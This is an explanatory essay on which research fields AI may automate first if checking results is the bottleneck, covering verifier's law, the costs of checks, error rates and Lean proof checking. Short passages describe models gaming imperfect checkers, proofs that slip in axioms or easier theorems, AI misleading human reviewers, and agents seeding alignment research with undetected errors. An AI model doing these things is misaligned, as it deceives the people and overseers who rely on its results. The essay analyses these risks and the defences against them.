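# Which research fields AI would automate first if checking results is the bottleneck

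## Producing results and checking them

Research is a loop of generation and checking. Generation means producing a candidate result, such as a proof, a drug, a chip design or a policy recommendation. Checking, or verification, means finding out whether the candidate is correct or does its job. The checker can be a computer program, a laboratory experiment, a clinical trial or a human expert. The outcome of each check shapes the next candidate, and the loop repeats until a candidate passes.

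Artificial intelligence (AI) has sped up producing results and checking them by very different amounts. AI systems can now produce proofs, designs and hypotheses in hours. In some research fields a computer can check them in seconds, while in others checking takes years. This difference between fields is the starting point for forecasting which ones AI will automate first.

One small problem in mathematics is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. A candidate answer is a list of eleven positions and angles. A short program can test whether any of the eleven overlap or stick out, and then measure the outer hexagon, all in well under a second. This check shows whether an arrangement is valid and beats the previous record, but showing that no better arrangement exists requires a proof.

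In medicine the same loop runs far more slowly. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring behind some 1.4 million cirrhosis deaths a year. Peltz picked two candidates based on the literature and long experience, and Co-Scientist, an AI agent that generates and ranks hypotheses, suggested three more. In tests on live human liver cells, Peltz's two showed no benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked the scarring and promoted regrowth. Five drugs is a small sample, and the cell tests are a proxy, an easier measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, which is whether patients get better. Finding out whether they do takes clinical trials. If the trials take five years, the drug's waiting time, meaning the time between proposing a result and learning whether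 it holds, is more than a hundred million times the hexagons'.

### When a field counts as automated

A field's degree of automation is the share of its accepted results that were produced and accepted without an expert steering the work, repairing it or vouching for it. If a field accepts 200 results in a year and 10 of them meet this standard, the field is 5% automated. A result can still count if a person posed the question. Each field sets its own standard for acceptance, which could be a proof program's approval in one field and a regulator's decision in another.

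This measure is biased towards the forecast in one respect. Where only a human expert can check results, the share is zero by construction, however good the AI's proposals are, until something else can do the checking. Finding that such fields come late would therefore give the forecast little support. The forecast's real test is whether fields with mechanical checkers move first, and whether cost and waiting time correctly predict the order of the remaining fields.

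The volume of AI output doesn't measure how much of a field is automated. The physicist Matthew Schwartz, working with Anthropic's model Claude, reported 36 manuscripts across 18 fields in three months, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*. Experts steered that work throughout. Schwartz found the results often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, and an ecologist who expected one of them to be met with indifference then helped turn it into a better model. Schwartz also admitted that he simply agreed with Claude in unfamiliar fields. Manuscripts produced this way add nothing to the automated share. Manuscript counts call for the same caution across science at large. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a study in the journal *Science* of more than two million preprints, which linked the use of language models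 to 36 to 60% more manuscripts per author. Among the AI-assisted papers, more complex writing went with a lower chance of publication, the reverse of the old pattern, so the extra manuscripts may not mean extra accepted results.

The number of researchers who use AI is also weak evidence of automation, and what they use it for matters more. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) use some form of AI every day. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of requests, the scientist came back to ask for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when the request called for more expertise. The other two thirds don't prove that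 scientists left the work to AI, since chat logs don't record what they checked elsewhere.

### Verifier's law

The best-known argument that ease of checking decides what AI learns to do comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei starts from the fact that solving and checking often take very different amounts of work. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in and a moment to check. A new diet goes the other way: anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, and it would take years to establish whether this does a population any good. Verifier's law is Wei's name for the claim that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei calls the one "proportional" to the other. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

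1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are.

The hexagon problem has all five. The diet fails on speed, and it also does badly on noise because people stray from diets and differ in health to begin with.

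The law works through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a checker scores each attempt. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A checker that takes one second per attempt can score 86,400 attempts a day, and a thousand copies can score 86 million. When each check takes five years, the training procedure has almost no scores to use in adjusting the model.

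Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reaches much the same view in *Verifiability*. He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write down the rules for it, as with typing or bookkeeping, and that the best predictor now is whether a model can practise the task. Practice requires an environment that is resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt. Wei's list has no separate entry for resettability, which matters a good deal outside mathematics, since a government, for example, cannot return its economy to an earlier state and try a different tax.

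Wei supports the law by pointing out that most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, are easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years has the first four properties, which leaves hardly any hard-to-check tests for comparison. The record therefore shows that AI does well on checkable tasks but gives little evidence of how much worse it does on others. The word "proportional" is also imprecise, since Wei gives no units for either side. Karpathy allows for exceptions to the law, because a skill that nobody can score may still improve if training on scorable tasks carries over to it, or if the model imitates people who have it. Karpathy describes this as something to hope for. If it happens on a large scale, fields could be automated in quite a different order.

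Easy checking also helps an AI after training is over, Ryan Greenblatt argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Given a large software engineering (SWE) job, an AI system can first write a set of tests and then work against them for as long as the budget lasts. Failed tests reveal bad decisions, which the system then corrects. Several AIs can write tests independently, so that a mistake in one set does not ruin the project. Greenblatt separates tasks that an AI can check while working from tasks that a developer can score during training but the AI cannot easily check alone. Greenblatt thinks the performance gap between these two groups is much larger than the gap between the second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If that is right, self-repair accounts for more of AI's success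 on checkable work than the training signal does.

Greenblatt's evidence is partly first-hand. With an hour or two of written guidance, an AI system worked on two software projects that would each take people roughly 3 to 30 person-years. It completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. These are one person's estimates, and Greenblatt does not disclose what the projects were. In a third trial, the system worked on a machine-learning problem that was also easy and inexpensive to check, but that people had already optimised heavily. It made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mostly because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them. So inexpensive checking helps a lot when a long series of small repairs can finish the job, but much less when the job needs a new idea.

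### Whether checking is the scarce part

Verifier's law is about tasks. Applying it to whole research fields requires a further premise, that results have become easy to generate and checking them is now the bottleneck.

The first half of the premise, that producing results is getting cheaper, has good support. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of model output at a fixed benchmark score may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on how high the score is. The rate also depends heavily on the test. In a second estimate the paper cites, the cost of solving a problem correctly fell about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only about 3-fold on another.

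Supply is growing too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts growth in computing capacity for running AI agents at 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agent work for every human workday.

These figures are for answers to exam questions and hours of machine work, and the cost of a research result is harder to estimate. Plausible candidate results have become cheap to generate in every field, though not free. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* points out that every model call, simulation and round of debate between agents still costs money.

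Producing a hypothesis can take far less time than checking it. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist. According to Google DeepMind, the system returned five ranked explanations within two days, and the first was the one the laboratory had spent years proving. Google DeepMind also says that starting with this explanation would have saved the team years. But Penadés could recognise it as correct only because his team had already done the experiments. A laboratory that hadn't done them would still have had a great deal of work to do to test the five plausible explanations.

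Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that checking results has not become easier at anything like the rate that producing them has. In Ma's account, writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of labour, and this effort was a safeguard few people had noticed, because it kept out many bad papers. Now that AI has weakened that safeguard, the work falls on reviewers, who have to reconstruct each argument from prose. Ma cites a preprint server that began requiring prior peer review for computer science survey articles in October 2025, because AI had made them so quick to write, and a report that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at a major AI conference. In laboratory science, a more basic obstacle is experimental validation itself, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes as still expensive and time-consuming.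 Even a fully robotic laboratory has to wait for cells to grow.

The broadest evidence comes from the survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom by Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and elsewhere. The scientists reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, adds that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Nearly a quarter said their constraint was physical experiments or data collection, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

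The scientists also spend time checking the AI's output. Of those who save time with AI, 88% spend more than a tenth of the saved time on this checking, and nearly half spend more than a quarter. The share was highest in health and the life sciences, where verifying a result can require more laboratory work. Still, someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking gains more than five hours. The time spent checking AI output is therefore probably bearable for most respondents, and the backlog is better evidence that checking limits the pace of research.

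Even the backlog figure has limits, because it rests on scientists' reports about their own work. The survey had no comparison group working without AI, so some of the growth may have other causes, such as tight laboratory budgets. It also did not measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble that many seem worth considering, but a backlog of weak ideas would grow in the same way, and the bottleneck would then be generating good hypotheses. The survey did not count accepted results either, so it cannot be used to judge how automated any field is.

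*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), a much smaller study, found the same problem in three teams doing research with AI assistants under time pressure. The teams logged 33 exchanges with the AI, accepted the output of one, and recorded no verdict on 27. Some verdicts may be missing only because nobody stopped to fill in the log. But members of all three teams complained that they had no time to take in what the AI produced, and two of the teams cut back their use of it at important moments.

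The evidence makes it likely that checking is the bottleneck in experimental science. The case is weaker for fields limited by a shortage of good ideas, as in Greenblatt's machine-learning trial. A rival account is that fields with good existing data move first. According to Stanford HAI, the clearest breakthroughs so far cluster in such fields, including structural biology and materials science. But a field can be rich in data while its new results remain slow to check. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) favors the checking account, and suggests that disciplines may speed up at different rates depending on how well they can remove their validation bottlenecks. The forecast extends this idea: if checking is what limits research, AI will automate fields roughly in order of how cheaply, quickly and reliably each can check its results.

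## How the cost of a check limits the speed of a field

A check can be fast but unreliable, or reliable but ruinously expensive, so a single scale from easy to hard would hide differences that matter for the forecast. Six measures make fields easier to compare:

- Money per check: what one verdict costs in labour, materials and computing.
- Waiting time: how long the verdict takes.
- Parallel capacity: how many checks can run at once.
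- Error rates: the false-accept rate is the share of wrong results that pass, and the false-reject rate is the share of right results that fail.
- Resistance to gaming: how hard it is to pass the check without achieving what the check is for.
- Coverage: how much of what people want from a result the check tests.

The work needed to check a result matters mostly in relation to the work needed to produce it. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. In published research, Ma notes, every careful reader has to repeat the check. A field can keep up only while the time per check, multiplied by the number of results, stays within the time its members have. If reviewers have 50,000 hours a year and a careful review takes ten, they can handle 5,000 papers. If AI raises the number of papers to 10,000, either half of them go unreviewed or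 each gets half the time.

The number of results a field gets in a year depends on how long each test takes and how many tests can run at once. A laboratory that runs 600 three-month tests at a time produces 2,400 results a year. A second laboratory of the same size would double that number, but the first result would still take three months.

A check's error rate is hard to measure because doing so requires a better check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined AI systems that write many programs and keep one that passes a set of tests. The researchers then graded the chosen programs on extended versions of those tests and found wrong programs that had passed the original ones. A field whose best checker is a human expert has the same difficulty, because it has no better check for measuring how often the expert is wrong.

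A checker that rarely makes mistakes on ordinary candidates can still be gamed. The same paper warns that models trained against an imperfect checker may learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of solving the task. The false-accept rate can therefore rise during training even though the checker stays the same.

A check may also cover only some of what matters about a result. Ma distinguishes a result's validity from its novelty and significance. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can show that a theorem is valid even if it is neither new nor interesting.

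### The ladder of checks

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks checks in eight tiers by their soundness (whether a pass guarantees that the result is true) and their resistance to gaming.

| Tier | Check | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| I | Proof assistant | Theorem proving |
| II | Tests that a computer can run | Software |
| III | Physical experiment or simulator | Robotic laboratories |
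| IV | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews |
| V | Proxy score, often from a trained model | Automated research loops |
| VI | Human expert's judgement | Work shared between people and AI |
| VII | Agreement among AI agents, or logs of their work | Multi-agent systems |
| VIII | A model's own judgement | AI grading of AI output |

Only checks in the top tier guarantee that a result is correct. A program that passes its tests may still fail on untested inputs. An equation that fits experimental data may describe the wrong mechanism, and a review can cite every source accurately and still draw a false conclusion. Trained scoring models can also go wrong without warning on cases unlike their training data, whereas a test that cannot run produces an error message.

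The ladder ranks individual claims, and one system can make claims on several tiers. When an AI system designs a chip, a simulator may test the circuit's behaviour (Tier II) while another AI model judges qualities of the layout that the simulation does not score (Tier VIII). Ding and colleagues warn that people tend to trust a system's other claims more because of its best-checked one.

The ladder leaves out money and waiting time, which is a serious gap in a guide to which fields AI will automate first. Tier III includes both simulators that finish in minutes and medical evidence that takes years to collect. Ding and colleagues do discuss the medical case, in which an AI system that predicts the outcome of a clinical trial has nothing to check the prediction against because nobody has run the trial yet. A reviewer can only confirm that the reasoning is consistent. The order of the middle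 tiers is also debatable. Ding and colleagues place human experts below trained scoring models because an AI system can mislead a person, yet they concede that any single trained checker is open to attack. An experienced chemist reading a short argument may well be a safer check than a scoring model.

The lower tiers also mix two kinds of difficulty. Some results take a lot of time or resources to check, even though everyone agrees on what would settle them. To find out whether a new paint lasts thirty years outdoors, someone can coat a few panels and wait. For other results, nobody knows what would settle the question. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls work of this second kind "fuzzy", meaning that it has no clear evaluation criteria and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. The paper's main example is alignment research, the study of how to make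 AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It argues that AI agents could fill this research with undetected errors without intending sabotage, and that the resulting safety assessments could be convincing but badly wrong.

A rough way to separate the two kinds is to ask whether unlimited money and time would be enough to check a result. They would be for the paint, so paint research becomes easier to automate as tests get cheaper or if someone finds a good proxy for thirty years of weather. Neither change helps when nobody knows what to test. People may still accept AI's answers to fuzzy questions because the answers are persuasive. The field would then count as automated by this forecast's measure, although nobody could say how many of its accepted results were right.

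### Error rates at high volume

Suppose AI proposes 10,000 candidates, 1% of them are correct, and the checker passes 90% of the correct ones. The field then accepts 90 correct results. If the checker's false-accept rate is 5%, the field also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong candidates, so only 15% of its accepted results are correct. If the rate is 0.01%, the field accepts about one wrong candidate, and 99% of its accepted results are correct.

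The 5% checker would work well enough on candidates that were proposed more carefully. If 50 of 100 candidates were right, it would pass 45 right results and two or three wrong ones. It does badly on the AI's output because so few of the candidates are right, and producing more of them doesn't change that share. Ten times as many candidates of the same quality would give 900 right results and 4,950 wrong ones. The share of right results would still be 15%, and someone would have ten times as many errors to find.

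Making more attempts does improve the odds when a system submits only one answer to a problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a formula for a system that picks at random among the attempts its checker accepts. As attempts increase, the chance of submitting a right answer levels off at the share of accepted attempts that are right. With the numbers above, ten attempts give a 7.0% chance of success with a checker that passes 5% of wrong answers, and 8.6% with one that passes none. After a thousand attempts, the 5% checker still gives only 15%, while the 0.01% checker gives 99% and the perfect one nearly 100%. An accurate checker is therefore far more valuable when attempts are easy to generate.

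The same effect shows up in practice. Iyengar reports that a small language model, given repeated attempts at a set of competition mathematics problems, solved 98% of them at least once. Choosing the most common answer to each problem, a crude form of checking, gave the right answer for only about 43%.

Adding checkers helps less than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on another mathematics test got past at least six of eight AI judges. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) increased an AI judge's votes on each proof from 16 to 64, while limiting wrongful rejections to 5%. The share of wrong solutions caught fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on one set of problems and stayed at 35.6% on another. A checker that misses 60% of wrong results would pass nearly 6,000 of them in the example above. However, simple voting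 was only a baseline, and the paper's own method caught more.

A field may also need better checks because it has made progress. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models an AI system that generates candidates, checks them, and trains on the ones that pass. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, a smaller share of its candidates is both right and new. Suppose the field wants at most 10% of newly accepted results to be wrong. If 1% of candidates are right and new and the rest are wrong, the check can falsely accept about 0.1% of wrong candidates. If the share falls to 0.1%, the limit drops to about 0.01%. *NOVA* calls this the "contamination trap". Training on accepted results can make it worse, since a wrong result that passes may lead the system to generate more like it. The argument is mathematical, and a generator that learned to produce fewer wrong candidates would ease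 the requirement.

Accepted errors also accumulate. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) approximates the number of false findings in circulation as publications per year, times false findings per publication, times years until correction. If a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, one in ten contains a false finding, and correction takes five years, about 500 false findings are in circulation at any time. Doubling output without speeding up correction raises that to 1,000. The paper argues that generative AI increases both the number of publications and the false findings in each, while correction gets no faster.

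### When the checker is a human expert

Expert time has a price, and the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of research and other work around it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Their formula for the cost of checking a result is

cost = expert's wage × waiting time ÷ experience.

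The cost of a check is the expert's wage, which represents the value of their time, multiplied by the waiting time until the result is known to be right or wrong, and divided by the expert's experience. It is divided by experience because a seasoned expert can often foresee an outcome without waiting for it. In an invented example with a twelve-month waiting time, an expert who earns $10,000 a month and has an experience score of 10 can check a result for $12,000, while a novice who earns $4,000 a month and has a score of 2 costs $24,000. But if experts become so scarce that their pay triples, the expert's check costs $36,000, which is more than the novice's.

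Catalini and colleagues then ask whether a machine can do a task for less than a person's wage, and whether checking the output costs less than anyone is willing to pay. The answers give four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The runaway risk zone complicates the forecast. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI there even though checking is expensive, because unchecked output is cheap and competitors are using it too. People would then not know which results to trust. Whether AI's results counted as accepted would depend on the field's standards, which could weaken under commercial pressure.

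In the model, checking can also become more expensive over time, because people gain experience by doing routine work and AI takes over routine work first. In the simplest version, a profession's long-run experience is proportional to the time its members spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If AI removes half of that time and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves, and at the same wage the cost of every check doubles. Training on simulated cases could prevent this, but somebody would have to pay for it.

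The assumption that checkers are human is harder to accept. Catalini and colleagues build it into their definitions. Once a check becomes mechanical, like an automatic software test, they reclassify it as execution, the kind of work machines do. So the formula doesn't cover proof assistants or software tests, which are used to check results in the fields the forecast puts first. It is more useful for fields further down the order, where experts still judge the results. The model does include AI judges, with a penalty for making the same mistakes as the AI they judge. Iyengar's results support some penalty, but Catalini and colleagues assume it is large without estimating it.

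Even for human checkers, the formula is incomplete. The thirty-year paint test needs only some panels, a field and an occasional visit, so its cost has little to do with an expert's wage. Catalini and colleagues justify multiplying the wage by the waiting time by arguing that the expert is responsible for any error until it comes to light. That describes an investor's position fairly, but it fits a laboratory less well. An experienced chemist also can't make paint weather faster, and instead replaces the test with a prediction, whose error rate the formula omits.

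### The most that better machines can do

If machines do most of a project at almost no cost, the money that used to pay for those parts can go to the remaining tasks, which are the bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models how much this helps. In the model, the benefit depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another. A negative number called theta describes this dependence. The further theta is below zero, the less extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of another.

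Suppose a project has ten equally important tasks, all done by people, and a budget of $10 million. It spends $1 million on each task, which buys one unit of output per task. If machines then become infinitely good at nine of the tasks, those nine cost practically nothing, so the full $10 million can go to the tenth task and buy ten units of it.

If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all (theta equal to minus infinity), progress equals the output of the scarcest task. That output has risen from 1 to 10, so research goes ten times as fast.

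At theta = -1, progress is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, an average that low values pull down heavily. For ten tasks, it is 10 divided by the sum of 1/output over all the tasks. At the start, each task adds 1 to the sum, so progress is 10 ÷ 10 = 1. Once machines do nine of the tasks, those nine add nothing and the tenth adds 1/10, so progress is 10 ÷ (1/10) = 100, a hundred times the starting rate.

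In general, if people still do a share h of the tasks, the greatest possible speed-up is (1/h) raised to the power 1 - 1/theta:

| Share of tasks left to people | No substitution | Theta = -1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

Assuming infinitely good machines is generous. If machines are instead ten times as cost-effective as people at 90% of the tasks, the speed-up is 5.3-fold without substitution and 6.8-fold at theta = -1. How strongly the tasks depend on each other matters much less in this case than it does when machines are infinitely good.

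Jones's examples start from laboratories that spend a third of their budget on machines and other non-labour inputs. At theta = -1, making all of these inputs infinitely productive speeds up research only 2.25-fold, because people still do everything else. If AI can take over only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest depend on microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, the gain is 1.44-fold. If infinitely productive machines do 90% of the human tasks as well as all the existing machine tasks, the limit rises to 225-fold. Jones expects the largest gains in fields that are nearly all thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and modest gains where experiments make up much of the work.

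Whether checking fits the tenfold or the hundredfold case depends on how far better candidates can reduce the number of tests a field needs. If every candidate needs its own test and the quality of candidates stays the same, generating more of them doesn't replace any tests. But if AI proposes better candidates, the field needs fewer tests for each right result. In the earlier example, where 1% of candidates were right and the checker passed 90% of those, a field needed about 111 checks for every right result it accepted. If 10% were right, it would need about 11. Jones's theta of -1 is an illustrative assumption, and the right value may differ from field to field.

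The calculation also assumes that the field can buy ten times as much of the remaining task at the old price. Jones takes wages as given, which is reasonable for one laboratory but less so for a whole field that competes for the same few specialists. If no additional specialists are available, the tenth task stays at one unit, and the speed-up falls from tenfold to none without substitution, and from a hundredfold to tenfold at theta = -1. These figures describe the initial jump in the rate of progress. Jones cites evidence that further progress in computer chips and in the wider economy gets harder as it accumulates, which would shrink the gain over time.

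### Waiting that money cannot shorten

Researchers can move money from one task to another, but they can't do the same with the months a cell culture needs to grow. Suppose a project takes ten months, four of which are unavoidable waiting. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would take four months, a speed-up of 2.5 times. More generally, if a fraction s of the original time is unavoidable waiting and everything else becomes k times as fast, the project takes s + (1 - s)/k of its original time. The speed-up cannot exceed 1/s, however large k becomes.

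Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to work shared between people and AI. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from hardware design. If engineers spend 20% of a project producing designs, and AI makes that part 20 times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.235 times as fast. Even if AI produced designs instantly, the project would be only 1.25 times as fast. AI that also sped up testing and debugging would raise this maximum.

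The calendar limit and Jones's limit can both hold for the same laboratory. At theta = -1, AI might let it make a hundred times as much progress for the same money. But if a quarter of each project is unavoidable waiting, no single project can finish more than four times as fast, so most of the gains would come from running more projects at once. According to *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), robots already speed up work in biology mainly by running many experiments at once and around the clock.

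Running projects in parallel helps most when they don't depend on each other. A field that needs the result of one five-year test to design the next can complete four rounds in twenty years, whether it runs ten tests at a time or ten thousand.

AI can still save time by reducing the number of rounds. Suppose a team needs five rounds to find a working material, and each round takes one month of design and three months of testing, for a total of twenty months. Instant design would cut this to fifteen months. If AI also chose candidates well enough to succeed in the second round, the team would finish in six months, more than three times as fast as before. Better choices would avoid the other nine months of testing, so those months don't belong in s.

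## Formal mathematics

Mathematicians can check results without waiting for physical experiments, and they have the most reliable checker of any research field. Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013, can confirm a proof too long for any person to read in full. However, it can only check proofs written in its own formal language, and most mathematics is still written in ordinary prose.

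### How a computer checks a proof

This is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ)
    (hm : ∃ a : ℕ, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b : ℕ, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : ℕ, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and ∃ means "there exists". The first three lines state that if m is twice some number a and n is twice some number b, then m + n is twice some number c. The last three lines are the proof. They extract a and b from the assumptions and use a + b as c. That leaves the equation m + n = 2 × (a + b), which `omega`, a routine for whole-number arithmetic, proves.

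Lean expands these instructions into a proof with every logical step written out. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Routines such as `omega` sit outside the kernel, so a mistake in one of them should make a proof fail rather than let a false theorem through. If someone gave a instead of a + b, the proof would need m + n = 2a, which is false unless n is zero, so Lean would reject it.

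When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, the basic assumptions of its logic. A submission could still mislead by adding the desired result as an extra axiom, or by proving an easier theorem under the same name. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes Comparator, a program that guards against both and comes from the non-profit that develops Lean. It compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

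The trusted copy can still be wrong. If the example declared c to be a real number instead of a natural number, the theorem would hold for any two numbers (for 1 and 2, c would be 1.5). The kernel would correctly accept a proof, but the theorem would no longer be about evenness. Lean's conventions can also cause errors in the statement. For example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 - 3 = 0 is a theorem.

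Lists of research problems contain similar flaws. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, dropped one version of Vaught's conjecture, a problem in logic, because it followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Anyone who assumed that hypothesis could have "solved" the problem in a few lines.

### Translating mathematics into Lean

Formalising a published proof, or turning it into Lean code, means supplying every step that mathematicians leave out because a trained reader can fill it in. This used to take enormous effort. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations, and referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it after years of review. The Indian Express reports that formalising it then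 took about 20 work-years.

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, following the known proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had led a human effort to formalise the same theorem since 2024, compiled the code and checked it himself.

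Fermat's Last Theorem is a convenient case because its statement is short: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anyone who reads that line and trusts the standard definitions behind it knows what the other 13 million lines prove. Many research statements depend on long chains of specialised definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change the meaning.

AI agents can check each other's translations, as the Claude agents did, and this caught several false statements early. Those errors would have come to light anyway, because nobody can prove a false intermediate statement. But a final statement can be true and still mean the wrong thing, so someone who knows the intended problem has to read it. When Adamczewski and Bloom built their test of AI systems on open problems, AI translated 18 of the conjectures into Lean, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the website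 the problems came from, reviewed every one.

Checking the statement still doesn't establish that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate a wrong proof of a true theorem into Lean. The theorem was that x³ - x² - x + 1 is never negative when x is at least -1. The proof factorised the expression as (x - 1)(x + 1)², which gives -1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The chatbot found the correct factorisation, (x - 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the theorem, so the code compiled even though the original proof was wrong.

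Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in the fluid-flow proof that OpenAI published in September 2026. One estimate in the paper requires bounds on four more derivatives of a function than it gives. The closest Lean version requires five more, so it is weaker. A mathematician who uses the paper's version relies on an estimate that Lean's kernel has not checked. The group also argues that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice. The Lean theorem still holds. In the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, one of Bastounis's colleagues, says the code probably contains a solution, though a different one from the paper's.

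### From 700 old problems to 722 manuscripts

Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, left behind more than a thousand problems, which Bloom's website collects. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 that the site then marked as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and an AI checker inside it discarded all but 212 answers. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe what happened when mathematicians graded the rest. They could clearly mark 200 as right or wrong:

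| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Eight of the 13 useful answers were already in the literature. The experts thought none of the five that seemed new was substantial enough for a research paper. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include both new and old proofs and the 700 included problems that people had already solved.

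The 50 correct answers to the wrong question matter most for the forecast. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* treats them as a kind of gaming, in which the system reinterprets a question to make it easy. Feng and colleagues mostly blame ambiguity, because nobody had given Aletheia the website's definitions. Either way, if AI had also translated the questions into Lean with the same misreadings, the kernel would have rejected the 137 wrong answers and could have passed the other 63, of which only 21% were useful. A formal statement fixed in advance by an expert would have removed many of the 50. It would not have helped with the project's longest step, searching the literature for earlier solutions, which reduced the count of new results from nine to five.

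On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems that an unreleased model had attempted. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, judges that many would be publishable in top journals if correct, but notes that nobody had verified about half of them at release. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one had invalidated a construction that the other two used. It revised fourteen more within days. According to The Indian Express, 300 of the remaining 719 main results, or 42%, had a formal proof in Lean.

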